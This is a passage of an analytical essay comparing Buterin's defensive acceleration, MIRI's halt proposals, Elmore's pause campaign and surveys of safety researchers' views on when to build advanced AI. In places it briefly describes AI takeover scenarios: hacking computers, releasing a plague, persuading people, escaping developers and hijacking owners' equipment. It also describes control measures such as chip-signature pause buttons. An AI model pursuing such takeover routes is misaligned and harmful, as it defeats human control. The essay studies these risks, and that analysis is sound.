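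The earlier the virus is detected, the fewer people are ill when the precautions begin. If each case infects 1.5 other people, detecting the virus four rounds of infection sooner means about a fifth as many new cases per round at the time of detection. Buterin would look for early signs in sewage and public posts online. He also wants people to have a vaccine within a month, made locally from published instructions and taken as a nasal spray.

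Filters work against both natural and engineered viruses, and they are hard to use as weapons. They don't require stay-at-home orders, which Buterin thinks caused a lasting political backlash during COVID. They would also prevent ordinary illness even if all the fears about AI turned out to be wrong. But nobody has tried the whole system, which depends on cheap devices that could recognize a new virus within about a day of its identification.

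### A techno-optimist's pause

Buterin found the most convincing objection to his 2023 essay in the AI safety community. Critics there argued that defenses like these could take half a century to build, so if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, people must also slow dangerous technologies, not only speed up good ones. Buterin had given no definite way to do that. He had only wondered whether people might prefer a ban on extremely advanced AI research, perhaps with an exception for medicine, to rules that let a few companies continue.

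In 2025 Buterin answered with two proposals. The first is to make people legally liable for harm their AI causes. He would start with users, because they decide what the AI does, and would include the companies that build the models or offer them as a service, because they can afford to pay. More unusually, he suggests making owners liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. A company that ran insecure computers would then have a reason to fix them in advance. The rule would be hard on a small hospital whose machines a hostile AI had taken over, and liability wouldn't restrain armies, which Buterin considers the most likely source of a disaster.

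If he were convinced the world needed stronger measures, he would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical time. Manufacturers would put a security chip into industrial AI hardware but not into home computers. To keep running, the hardware would need new signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The same signatures would unlock all of this hardware worldwide, so the bodies couldn't switch off one country's hardware and leave another's running, or quietly exempt an army.

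Buterin argues that the mere ability to pause would do developers little harm. He thinks a year of work in an emergency could be worth a hundred years of complacent effort. Bostrom's case for a pause just before launch also assumes a burst of progress on safety, and neither assumption has been tested. Buterin expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in about five years whatever a supercomputer can do today, so the cut in computing power couldn't last, and people would have to use the time to build stronger defenses.

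The proposal also gives up some of the decentralization Buterin values. All three bodies would have to sign, so any one of them could refuse and stop most of the world's AI, including AI that doctors and scientists were using. That is a great deal of power for three organizations, even if, as Buterin might reply, a power to stop everyone equally is less dangerous than a power to choose who may continue.

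Buterin has continued to prefer developing a way to pause AI over stopping it immediately. In December 2025, when Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to building large data centers, Buterin replied that people should work on a "pause button" instead, Asianet Newsable reported. In July 2026 he was open to slowing or pausing AI if circumstances justified it, and suggested agreeing in advance on warning signs such as a severe economic crisis or a large security threat, according to the Russian state broadcaster RT's *Creador de Ethereum expone los 2 posibles escenarios ante el avance* (2026). He added that humanity had no fully satisfactory plan for superintelligence.

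A person can therefore regret every year of delay in medicine and still want governments to be able to turn off nearly all AI hardware. On pausing, Buterin is closer to many researchers who favour restraint than to Andreessen, although he would turn off the hardware only after a warning and they would stop sooner.

### Who has taken up the idea

Much of the money for this kind of work has come from Buterin. In 2021 the makers of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, sent him a huge number of their coins for publicity. Part of that windfall paid for Balvi, an organization that funds open-source work on airborne disease, including vaccines, research into germ-killing ultraviolet light, and air monitoring in India and Sri Lanka. The start-up investor Entrepreneur First has run a program for founders of defensive companies. Ethereum's 2024 conference set aside a day for d/acc, where Buterin gave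 a short talk, *The d/acc Vision* (2024).

In January 2025, Buterin was pleased that the day had got people from very different fields interested in each other's work. He also listed progress on open-source vaccines, indoor air, Community Notes and prediction markets, where people bet on future events. But Community Notes and prediction markets are older than d/acc, so their success mainly shows that he had picked promising projects. None of this shows that his essay has made people safer from a pandemic or from AI.

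Vitalik Buterin's largest known gift to an AI safety organization went badly from his point of view. In 2021 he gave some of his Shiba Inu coins to the Future of Life Institute. He expected it to get $10 million to $25 million for them, but it got about $500 million, according to Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?*. In March 2026 he complained that the institute had since turned to large-scale political campaigning. He also thought its main approach to biological safety, building refusals into AI models and DNA-making machines, was fragile because people can get around them. He feared that relying on refusals could lead to a ban on open-source AI and then to support for one dominant "good-guy" company. He did praise a declaration the institute supported on keeping humans in charge of AI.

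There is little evidence that many safety researchers support his whole programme. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave him feedback on the 2023 essay, but people often comment on drafts they disagree with. Many do accept part of it. The Singapore agenda includes research on societal resilience, and Amodei expects AI to help people defend themselves against AI.

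Someone can believe that better defenses reduce the danger without sharing Buterin's principle that no small group should control AI. The belief about defenses is compatible with working at a frontier lab and even with wanting that lab to stay ahead, both of which are much harder to reconcile with Buterin's principle.

Buterin thinks d/acc might win over AI developers because it gives them something to build. As he saw it in 2023, the safety movement mostly told them to stop, while accelerationists told them they were already heroes. He wanted to tell them to build profitable things but choose more carefully what they build. That appeals to people who love building technology, whatever they think about the risks, so it's hard to infer much from someone's support for d/acc about why they want AI.

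### Telling defense from attack

Nielsen liked the essay but thought Buterin's central distinction would be hard to apply. Countries with nuclear weapons often describe them as defensive, and a government can kill people by withholding a vaccine, although nobody would call the vaccine a weapon. Buterin had anticipated this problem and compared defense to freedom, an idea people find useful even though they argue about whether high taxes reduce or increase it.

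That answer works for air filters, which are clearly defensive, but less well for AI. A model that is good at finding flaws in software helps both the people repairing the software and the people breaking into it. A developer could give defenders access first, but then the developer would decide who counts as a defender, which is the kind of power Buterin distrusts.

### Paying for protection

Nielsen also asked how d/acc would make safety profitable, and wrote that appealing to developers' values might not be enough. Safety is often a public good: people benefit from it whether or not they pay, so companies supply too little of it. He thought the makers of the COVID vaccines had captured almost none of the value they created, and that the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit.

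Buterin's liability rules are a partial answer, since they would make weak security costly. He also wants better ways to fund public goods, such as quadratic funding, which divides a pool of matching money in a way that favors projects with many small donors. Under its basic formula, a hundred people who give $1 each to a project attract $9,900 in matching money, whereas one person who gives $100 attracts none. Buterin admits that it can become a popularity contest in which obscure but essential software gets nothing. In a newer scheme, jurors answer small questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third, and competing AI models use their answers to estimate the remaining answers.

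These schemes may suit open-source software. But pooled donations are unlikely to match what investors spend on making AI more capable, so d/acc probably needs governments to pay for protection or require it.

### Defense against a superintelligence

Better defenses might also fail against an AI much smarter than the people who built them. Buterin replied in 2025 that an AI trying to take over could hack computers, release a plague, or persuade people to trust it or distrust one another, and that there is a kind of defense against each. But people have already thought of these attacks, and a superintelligence might find others or design a disease that doesn't spread through the air.

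He also doesn't expect several superintelligent systems to keep each other in check. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he explained how a small lead can become decisive. If all AI systems improve exponentially at the same rate, one that is 10 percent ahead stays 10 percent ahead, but if the growth rate itself keeps rising, its relative lead grows. A single great discovery could also let the leader make all the later ones before anyone else. This gives labs a strong reason to race and makes it less likely that widely shared defenses would be enough.

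Buterin hopes that people and machines will eventually merge. For now he wants AI to be a tool that responds to its user at every step, like a photo editor in which an artist and an AI work together. Later, devices that connect brains to computers would let them work together more closely, until any superintelligence was partly human. In February 2026 he objected when a developer presented a highly autonomous AI agent, and warned against "lengthening the feedback distance" between people and AI, according to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026). Nielsen doubts that merging would keep ordinary people in control. He notes that anyone is allowed to modify an open-source browser but hardly anyone is able to, so power stays with the people who make the tools.

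Nielsen's greatest concern was that scientists might discover what he calls "recipes for ruin", technologies that are trivial to make and could destroy civilization. He finds d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist, but if some do, he thinks the only protection is for nobody to learn them, and d/acc doesn't explain how to ensure that. Buterin's pause would delay such a discovery by a year or two but not prevent it.

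### Racing ahead to be safe

In November 2026 Buterin discussed safety-minded people who want their own lab to win. The blogger Scott Alexander had defended what he called plan C, in which the companies that care most about alignment would first build as large a lead as they could. When AI was about to become dangerous, they would pause together and work on making one system safe, then release it just before less careful rivals caught up. The plan resembles Bostrom's advice to reach AGI quickly and launch it slowly.

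Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, calls this practically the same as a nationalist plan to dominate AI, since in both cases people who believe they are the good guys race to get there first. He relies on a distinction Alexander once made between fair argument, which favours people who are right, and violence, which favours whoever is stronger. Buterin groups racing with violence, and thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everybody did the same.

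EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that the plan also assumes a company can align a powerful system and keep control of it during a race. If several labs adopted the plan, each might see the others as the threat. Buterin would rather spread defensive AI tools widely and divide a powerful model's weights, the numbers that make it work, among several countries. He also sympathizes with companies that let anyone download their models. But a company can't take back a model once people have downloaded it, so this would also give attackers dangerous abilities.

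Alexander replied that he had been misunderstood. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him as saying that his first choice is for everyone, including governments, to pause, and his second is for the most safety-minded companies to pause together. Both men would welcome a pause, at least under some conditions, and they disagree mainly about what a worried lab employee should do without one. Alexander wants racing to remain an option for careful companies. Buterin suggests that an employee who thinks the work is too dangerous could resign and publicly explain why, leave quietly, or move to work that is purely beneficial.

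## What restraint-minded researchers value and where they differ

Restraint-minded researchers would stop the most advanced AI sooner than Buterin would, without waiting for an emergency. The best-known among them say they want AI to help cure diseases, as Amodei does, and some want superintelligence to exist one day.

### The case for building it later

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Nate Soares leads. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). *Book Review* adds a condition that the title leaves out, which is that the superintelligence is built "under anything like present conditions using anything close to current techniques". The prediction is therefore about building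 it soon and leaves room for building it later.

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, a supplement on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they would consider it "a great tragedy" if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. They call "now or never" a false dichotomy because people could also take the time to do the job properly.

Yudkowsky used to be an accelerationist who hoped to create AI as quickly as possible. After several years, he recognized that a powerful AI would not turn out aligned unless people did the hard work of aligning it. He says he still wants the same future and changed his mind only about how to reach it. Haas expected scientists to drop a policy when evidence overturned the causal belief behind it, and Yudkowsky says he did that. He tells the story as a campaigner, and having changed sides can make him more persuasive,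 but he has held his present view for a long time.

### A halt with room for medicine

The most detailed plan for a halt comes from two members of MIRI's technical governance team, who were writing for the team and not for the whole institute. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare four courses the world might take:

- **Off switch and halt:** countries prepare to stop dangerous AI together, and later do so.
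- **US national project:** the American government races to build advanced AI and control it.
- **Light touch:** companies carry on much as they do now.
- **Threat of sabotage:** countries hold back each other's AI by threatening to attack it.

They rate the halt as the safest option overall, but they list "Slow AI benefits" among its drawbacks and fast economic benefits among the advantages of a light touch. They also admit that the halt has no close historical precedent. The technologies that countries have agreed to ban often had modest short-term benefits, whereas AI will probably be extremely useful, economically and militarily, before it reaches the point where they think development must stop.

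For now, restraint-minded researchers mainly ask for an off switch, meaning the laws, institutions and technical means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. Countries could build one without stopping any projects yet and without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. The most practical way to make shutdowns possible is to control the supply of specialized chips, because training advanced AI takes a great many of them, large numbers are easy to detect, and only a few firms can make them.

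A halt might begin with an emergency, such as an AI system that has escaped from its developers. Once the immediate danger was over, a short pause of months or years would give governments time to set up monitoring and negotiate. The United States might pause first, to show other countries that it was serious. The final stage would be a long moratorium, which Barnett and Scher say could last "years, decades, or centuries".

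During the moratorium, people could still use narrow AI (systems limited to particular tasks) on problems in biology and medicine. More uses would become legal as researchers came to understand AI better. Countries might also run one slow, cautious project to develop advanced AI together, much as European countries run the physics laboratory CERN. Governments could lift the moratorium once humanity had "justified confidence" that continuing would not cause a catastrophe.

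Barnett and Scher hope that a more mature field will eventually build advanced AI, but they don't say how confident the field would have to be first. They write that researchers don't yet know all the problems they would have to solve, so an opponent of AI could always argue that they might have missed one. A researcher who hopes for cures in her lifetime has good reason to worry that such arguments could delay AI for too long.

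At the end of the paper they list the beliefs that readers are most likely to dispute. Nearly all are causal:

- how hard alignment is, and how soon AI could cause a catastrophe
- whether countries could agree on a halt and enforce it
- whether defensive technology can keep up with new weapons
- whether anyone could win a race to superintelligence, given that the winner would probably lose control of it.

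Restraint-minded researchers don't expect anyone to dispute whether cures are worth having. They reject defensive acceleration, for example, because they think some weapons, especially biological ones, are much easier to make than to defend against. That is a factual objection, and it would be much weaker if Buterin's air filters and rapid tests turned out to work very well. A reviewer for Lawfare likewise concluded that Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis depends on three open questions of fact: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could defeat humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists.

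Barnett and Scher's request for an off switch is close to Anthropic's June 2026 call for an option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI. (Reletter's *PauseAI* reproduces the call from a campaign newsletter.) Anthropic wants the option in case the world needs it, while Barnett and Scher expect the world to need it for a long time.

### Signatories who want different things

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published by the Future of Life Institute on October 22, 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it "safely and controllably". Its background note begins by acknowledging that AI tools "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity". More than 15,000 people had signed by the evening of its release, according to the Future of Life Institute, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI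 Safety Newsletter #65* later put the total at over 50,000, including five Nobel laureates.

Restraint-minded researchers don't all want superintelligence eventually. Hardin (2026) quotes several of them in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, talks about how to "safely advance toward superintelligence" and says that frontier AI could help solve major global problems. The historian Yuval Noah Harari calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary" because he thinks people can get AI's benefits more safely from tools they control. If the proposed ban became permanent, Bengio would lose a good deal more than someone who agrees with Harari, who would lose very little.

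The signatories also disagree about what they signed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, calls it an unequivocal demand for a global ban. Both readings are possible because the ban is conditional. Signatories who expect developers to meet the conditions soon are agreeing to much less than those who think nobody ever will.

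Campaigns for restraint now include many people who don't work on AI. Unions and religious groups have endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI. In Haas's terms, this is a social movement, and Yudkowsky's hopes for superintelligence are a poor guide to what its other members want.

### When alignment is not enough

Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training, runs the campaign group PauseAI US. The international group PauseAI has withdrawn its endorsement of her group (forum post, *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*), so she can't speak for all pause campaigners. In the Future of Life Institute's profile *Holly Elmore*, she says she is motivated by a duty to protect sentient creatures, animals as well as people.

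Elmore asks for more than Yudkowsky and Soares do. Elmore and De Simone, in *Pausing AI is progress*, argue that solving alignment is "necessary but not sufficient" for going ahead with superintelligence. They imagine an AI that does what people want and makes better decisions than they do. People defer to it on one hard question after another, until it runs everything and they have become "a domesticated species", alive and perhaps even happy. Elmore and De Simone would also want, among other things:

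- trustworthy institutions to oversee the technology
- plans for mass unemployment
- protection against control by a few companies or one country
- broad agreement to go ahead, for example in a worldwide referendum.

Restraint-minded researchers accept that an aligned superintelligence might solve aging and disease. They would still want people to wait and think about what sort of future they want, and to compare that future with one in which the pause never ends.

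This is the clearest difference of principle between any of these writers and Amodei, because a perfect technical solution would not remove it. But it doesn't separate the two groups neatly, since Buterin also fears that people would become pets and still wants to keep building. Elmore has sometimes asked for less. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, a 2024 interview, she said that she would stop campaigning if someone solved safety, and that fifty years without progress would be a reason to stop AI development for good.

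In another interview, *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting* on the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Elmore suggested that humanity might spend as long as a century making sure AI was safe. She would like the benefits of safe AI, and thinks it would be even better if nobody had to die, but she also thinks it would be "pretty great" if everyone alive got to live out a natural lifespan.

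Some people in AI safety had told her they felt differently. A few said they supported alignment research but not a pause, because they were afraid of dying before AGI ended death. More than one said it would be disappointing just to live an ordinary life and retire. Yudkowsky and Soares have met people like this too. They write that some will quietly admit to wanting immortality for themselves, even at the risk of everyone else's life, and they call this "mustache-twirling villainy".

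These reports are second-hand and come from opponents, but they are useful because they describe what people say in private, where nobody is trying to recruit staff or impress investors. They are also consistent with the reaction of the LessWrong reader who welcomed Bostrom's paper because readers and their parents might die as a result of a pause.

Elmore's harshest words are for people who share her fears and join a lab anyway. When Carlsmith announced his move to Anthropic, she replied "Sellout", according to *The moral critic of the AI industry*. Both think advanced AI could well destroy humanity, but they disagree about whether a worried person does more good inside a company. Elmore says that labs have co-opted the people who cared about safety, while Carlsmith hopes to make Anthropic more careful. Their disagreement is mostly about the effects of joining a lab, though calling him a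 sellout is also a moral judgment.

### Why people signed the 2023 letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, an earlier attempt at restraint, said that developers should build powerful AI only when they were confident that its effects would be positive and its risks manageable. More than 50,000 people signed within two months, and many readers assumed that all the signers feared extinction.

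For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly all the early signatories from MIT, 143 emails in all. They interviewed 21 of the 37 people who contributed, including AI researchers, law professors and chief executives, and the rest filled in questionnaires.

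Almost none of these signatories had much hope that the letter would bring about a six-month pause. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter. They worried about false information, lost jobs and the power of a few companies, and most did not expect an apocalypse. They signed to give cautious developers an excuse to slow down, to push regulators to act, or to get the public's attention.

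Every respondent was hopeful about some aspect of AI. Steve Petersen, a philosopher, imagined fusion energy and cures for cancer, and Phillip Isola, a computer scientist, was excited about drug discovery. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, did not want OpenAI to stop what it was doing. James Koppel, by contrast, thought nobody should pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1 percent chance of wiping out humanity.

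The sample is too small and self-selected to show how common each view was. It does show that people can sign a request for a pause without expecting one, and that many of these signatories were not restraint-minded researchers. The signatories were reacting to GPT-4, and some may think differently about the models of 2026.

### Four points of comparison

The table compares typical positions. Individuals often fall between them, as Carlsmith does.

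| Question | Pro-building safety researchers | Restraint-minded researchers | Kind of belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much are the benefits worth? | Enough to justify some risk to everyone | A great deal, but not a gamble with everyone's life | Principled, though both groups value the cures |
| Who must prove what before building? | Developers test each model and stop if they find serious danger | Developers show that a system is safe before they build it | Both |
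| Who may impose a risk on everyone? | Careful labs may continue while the public debates | Nobody, without broad public agreement | Principled |
| Can people make up lost time? | Not if they die first, and less careful rivals may use the time | Mostly, through other research now and safer AI later | Mostly causal |

The groups are closer on how much risk is acceptable than their policies suggest. Koppel would refuse a 1 percent risk, while Aaronson thought he might accept 2 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares don't name a limit. They call it "madness" to accept that superintelligence would probably kill everyone and still insist on the gamble. But few people at the labs think it probably would, and someone who puts the risk at 2 percent can agree with that statement and keep working there.

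The second point depends partly on who should get the benefit of the doubt. Elmore thinks companies owe everyone on Earth a reasonable guarantee of safety before they build, and rejects the idea that they have a right to build whatever they like until someone finds a compelling reason to stop them. Amodei wants outside evaluators inside the labs but doesn't ask for proof in advance. He also wants slower progress, "so that risk prevention has time to keep up" (quoted in McKay, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Pause in AI Development, Sort Of*).

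The rest of that disagreement is about whether tests will detect danger before it is too late. If models become dangerous gradually, developers can test each one and stop in time. Elmore compares this kind of testing to clearing a minefield by walking across it, where one safe step is no evidence that the next will be safe. She rejects plans to pause at the last safe moment, such as the one Alexander defended, for the same reason. If developers knew which model would be the first dangerous one, she says, they would already have solved much of the problem.

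Yudkowsky and Soares object to the scale of the risk from advanced AI, because it would gamble the entire human species. They don't think that everyone must always consent to a risk. In *Are you anti-technology?*, they write that informed customers may risk their own lives on a mad invention if they want to, and they approve of some progress that killed bystanders, such as the coal that London burned while Britain industrialized.

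Clark and Amodei also want the public to have a say, but neither has offered the public a way to refuse. Not offering one is hard to explain to outsiders when the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all", as a former Anthropic employee quoted in *Politicians to Humanity* (Yildirim, 2026) put it. Elmore finds that many people assume executives who talk about extinction have a hidden purpose, because they can't imagine believing in that risk and building AI anyway.

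Supporters of restraint can overstate the public's agreement with them. In the Future of Life Institute's own poll, 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. But Hardin quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have counted everyone except the 5 percent who support unregulated development, including people who were undecided.

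### The people who die waiting

The best argument against a long halt is that people with fatal diseases would die before it ended. If advanced AI could cure them, the halt would deprive them of years of life.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that superintelligence would kill the same people. They think sick people have a better chance if ordinary medical research continues with help from narrow AI. For those who will die before the cures arrive, they recommend brain preservation, in the hope that doctors can revive them later. This last suggestion is much weaker than the others, because nobody has ever revived a preserved person and most of the people who will die this year have no way to arrange preservation. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that nobody has asked sick people whether they want to put their families in danger for a possible cure.

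A rough calculation shows how much the length of a halt matters. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people die in ten years. Suppose superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths from its first day, the assumption most favorable to building it. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so a ten-year halt would still save more living people than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 8 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, a reduction of less than 1 point would be enough.

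A forty-year halt is much harder to justify this way. Yearly deaths will rise as the world's population ages, so roughly 40 percent of the people alive today would die during the halt. On the same favorable assumption, the halt would have to lower the risk by about 40 percentage points. A reduction that large is possible on Yudkowsky's estimate, since he thinks disaster is nearly certain under present conditions, but impossible for someone who puts the risk at 20 percent. That person could still support a forty-year halt if they cared about future generations, or if they expected narrow AI to find most of the cures in the meantime.

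The argument for building therefore depends on three causal beliefs: that advanced AI would deliver cures much sooner than anything else could, that the cures would reach most patients, and that the danger is modest or would barely fall during a halt. It also depends on the principled belief that the deaths of people alive now can outweigh a threat to everyone who might live later.

### What nobody could undo

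Restraint-minded researchers reply that humanity can recover from a delay but not from extinction. If governments stop AI development and the danger turns out to be small, they can resume it and have the cures later. This difference is a strong reason for caution even for people who aren't sure that Yudkowsky is right.

A halt is temporary only if governments are able and willing to end it. Bans on human cloning have lasted for decades, and governments may never lift them. Barnett and Scher themselves warn that centralized control of computing power carries a major risk of authoritarian rule. They rate the danger that a halt would lock in something harmful as medium, no better than under a light-touch approach. If a dictatorship used the off switch to stay in power, the delay might be as permanent as the disaster it was meant to prevent.

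The argument also depends on no other catastrophe striking in the meantime. When Elmore's host suggested that a century without advanced AI might leave people defenseless against pandemics or climate change, she replied that rushing to build AGI was far more dangerous than either. She thinks an engineered pandemic is the most likely of these to wipe out humanity, and that AI is what would make one likely.

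Another worry is that chips and better methods would pile up during a halt, and AI would leap forward when the halt ended. Elmore doubts this because companies wouldn't keep making chips that nobody was buying. She cites the research group AI Impacts, which looked for such leaps in other technologies and found few, if any. Barnett and Scher are more concerned that better methods would let people build dangerous AI on ordinary hardware, making a halt harder to enforce every year.

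Most importantly, a halt is worthwhile only if researchers can make AI safer while it lasts. Anthropic has argued since 2023 that researchers need frontier models to do this. If so, a long halt might achieve little. Elmore is suspicious of that belief because it has made companies billions of dollars, and because researchers enjoy working with the models more than doing theoretical work that may lead nowhere. She would put money and talent into designs that might be safe from the start, though she says she doesn't fully understand the best-known proposal.

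## What surveys and interviews find about researchers' views

Amodei, Carlsmith, Yudkowsky and Elmore have explained their views at length, but most people who work on AI safety have published nothing about why they do it. Surveys and interviews give some idea of what the rest think. In one 2024 survey, most of the alignment researchers who answered said they wanted AI development paused or greatly slowed. However, none of the studies described here reports how many safety researchers do their work because they want AI's benefits.

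The largest surveys are of AI researchers in general, few of whom work on safety, so their results can't be taken as the views of safety researchers.

### Support for a pause among alignment researchers

A company that itself does alignment research ran the 2024 survey. About 125 technical alignment researchers responded, along with about 250 members of the effective altruism community, which tries to find the ways people can do the most good. The company advertised the survey on forums these groups use and gave $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. The alignment researchers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and many smaller organizations. Most were under 30, men outnumbered women by almost nine to one, and 18 percent led or helped lead an organization.

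More than 60 percent of respondents agreed at least somewhat with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". Respondents also generally thought that alignment research was not on track to succeed before AGI arrived, which is a reason to want more time. But they tended to think that progress in capabilities and alignment was compatible, although they had expected their colleagues to say the opposite. Many of them may therefore have still wanted more capable AI, but at a later date.

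The company also measured moral values with a questionnaire on traditionalism, compassion and liberty. Alignment researchers scored low on traditionalism and high on compassion, and their liberty scores were spread widely around the middle. On average, they valued liberty more and compassion less than the effective altruists did.

The company then tried to predict each researcher's opinions from these scores and from personality traits. It used a random forest, which combines many simple decision trees. The liberty score was the most useful predictor of responses to the statement about pausing or slowing. The company thought this made sense, since a pause would limit people's freedom.

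This is the closest any of these studies comes to linking a principled belief, in Haas's sense, with a view on the pace of AI, but the evidence is weak. A random forest's ranking shows how much a score helps with prediction, but not whether people who care more about liberty support a pause more or less. The company also used only personality and moral scores as predictors. Causal beliefs, such as how likely each researcher thought a catastrophe was, might have predicted the answers much better.

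Fewer than 15 percent of respondents had a strong taste for risk, and in questions about money, respondents generally were unusually willing to wait for a larger reward. In Bostrom's models, dislike of risk is a reason for caution, but valuing distant years highly makes a very long life worth more risk. However, choices about small sums of money are a poor guide to how someone would value living for centuries.

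### Two positions in one statement

The phrase "pausing or dramatically slowing" combines two policies that many people judge differently. Amodei, for example, wants a slowdown but not a pause. Someone with his views could agree with the statement because it includes slowing, while Elmore could agree because it includes pausing.

Suppose 100 researchers answer and 60 agree. All 60 might want pacing but not a pause, or all 60 might want a pause. If everyone who agreed supports at least one of the two policies, at least one policy has 30 or more supporters, but we can't tell which from the answers.

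The word "dramatically" adds to the uncertainty. Amodei hopes a slowdown will give safety research an extra year or two, which one reader might call dramatic and another modest. A researcher who wants a small slowdown might disagree with the statement, giving the same answer as an accelerationist. "Pausing" could mean six months or fifty years, and respondents had to guess whether every lab would pause or only the careful ones.

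It would be better to ask about each policy separately:

- Should all frontier labs slow the growth of AI capabilities over the next two years, without stopping it?
- Should they all stop until they meet a stated safety condition?
- Should they all stop with no fixed end?
- Should your own lab, or the lab you trust most, do any of these things alone?

Even clear answers to these questions wouldn't show whether people eventually want advanced AI. Yudkowsky, for example, would support a very long halt but thinks it would be a tragedy if nobody ever built superintelligence. So the 60 percent figure can't show how many alignment researchers are restraint-minded, or how many want AI built for its benefits.

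### When experts want AGI

Severin Field asked about this more directly in his 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of them authors of papers at a leading conference, and got 111 responses. He defined AGI as AI that is better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists, and asked which answer best described their position on when to build it:

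- never
- "Eventually, but not soon"
- soon, though at less than full speed
- at full speed, with developers making AI stronger and more general as quickly as they can.

Most of the safety researchers chose "Eventually, but not soon". Industry staff were more divided, and apparently 36 percent of them preferred rapid development.

This is the only result in these studies on whether safety researchers want AGI at all, and it suggests that most do. But only seven or eight safety researchers took part, judging by Field's figures. The shares given for each profession fit a total of 86 people, including eight who worked on safety, while the safety group's average scores fit a group of seven. Most of them came from a single fellowship program in Cambridge. If four out of seven randomly chosen safety researchers gave the same answer, the true share among all safety researchers could be anywhere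 from about 18 to 90 percent.

The popular answer, "Eventually, but not soon", also covers too wide a range of views. It fits both Carlsmith, who works at a frontier lab, and Yudkowsky, who would close the frontier labs down. Harari, who sees no need for superintelligence, would probably choose "never". Answers to Field's question can show whether people want AGI one day, but not whether they would wait five years or a hundred.

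Field also asked how far people agreed with nine statements about AI, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These were the average scores for four of them:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
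| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Industry staff were the least likely to call safety work a waste of time, but the most likely to think that people exaggerate the risks.

Views on when to build AGI correlated with causal beliefs. Among all respondents, those who wanted AGI soon gave the statement about turning AIs off an average score of 3.4, and those who never wanted it gave 1.8. This fits the idea that people disagree about AI mainly because they disagree about facts, but people who want AGI soon may instead have persuaded themselves that they could switch it off. None of the nine statements was about benefits, so Field couldn't compare the effect of hope with the effect of fear.

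### What safety experts criticize

Interviewers can follow up on an ambiguous answer. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organization FAR AI, an interviewer talked to 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. He chose them partly for seniority and variety and partly because he could reach them, and nobody from MIRI was available. *(He asked what human-level AI would look like, how it might cause a catastrophe, what could prevent one and what mistakes the safety community had made.)*

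In answer to the last question, three experts said it was a mistake to campaign for a pause, and one supported a pause. The other 13 may not have brought it up. One of the critics, Nora Belrose, argued that researchers would have to test their ideas on weaker models, that AI might leap forward when the pause ended, and that some developers would move to places with looser rules. Someone who cared only about preventing extinction could make all of these claims about a pause's effects, so opposition to a pause is not a sign that a researcher is hoping for cures.

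Five of the 17 thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed, although worries about safety had contributed to the founding of all three. Daniel Filan compared them to oil companies whose founders were all deeply worried about climate change. Jamie Bernardi was more positive about OpenAI, because the release of ChatGPT had made policymakers pay attention to AI. Several safety experts seem to have doubted that building AI carefully was a good way to make it safe.

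The more recent *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers people with more influence. The organizers of a summit on existential risk surveyed attendees in February 2026, and 59 agreed to share their answers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 was 25 percent, and individual estimates ranged from 5 to 95 percent. The median respondent thought there was an even chance of AGI by 2033.

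A person's estimate of the risk from AI doesn't show whether they want it built. Carlsmith puts the risk at a double-digit percentage and helps design Claude, while someone else with the same estimate might campaign for a ban.

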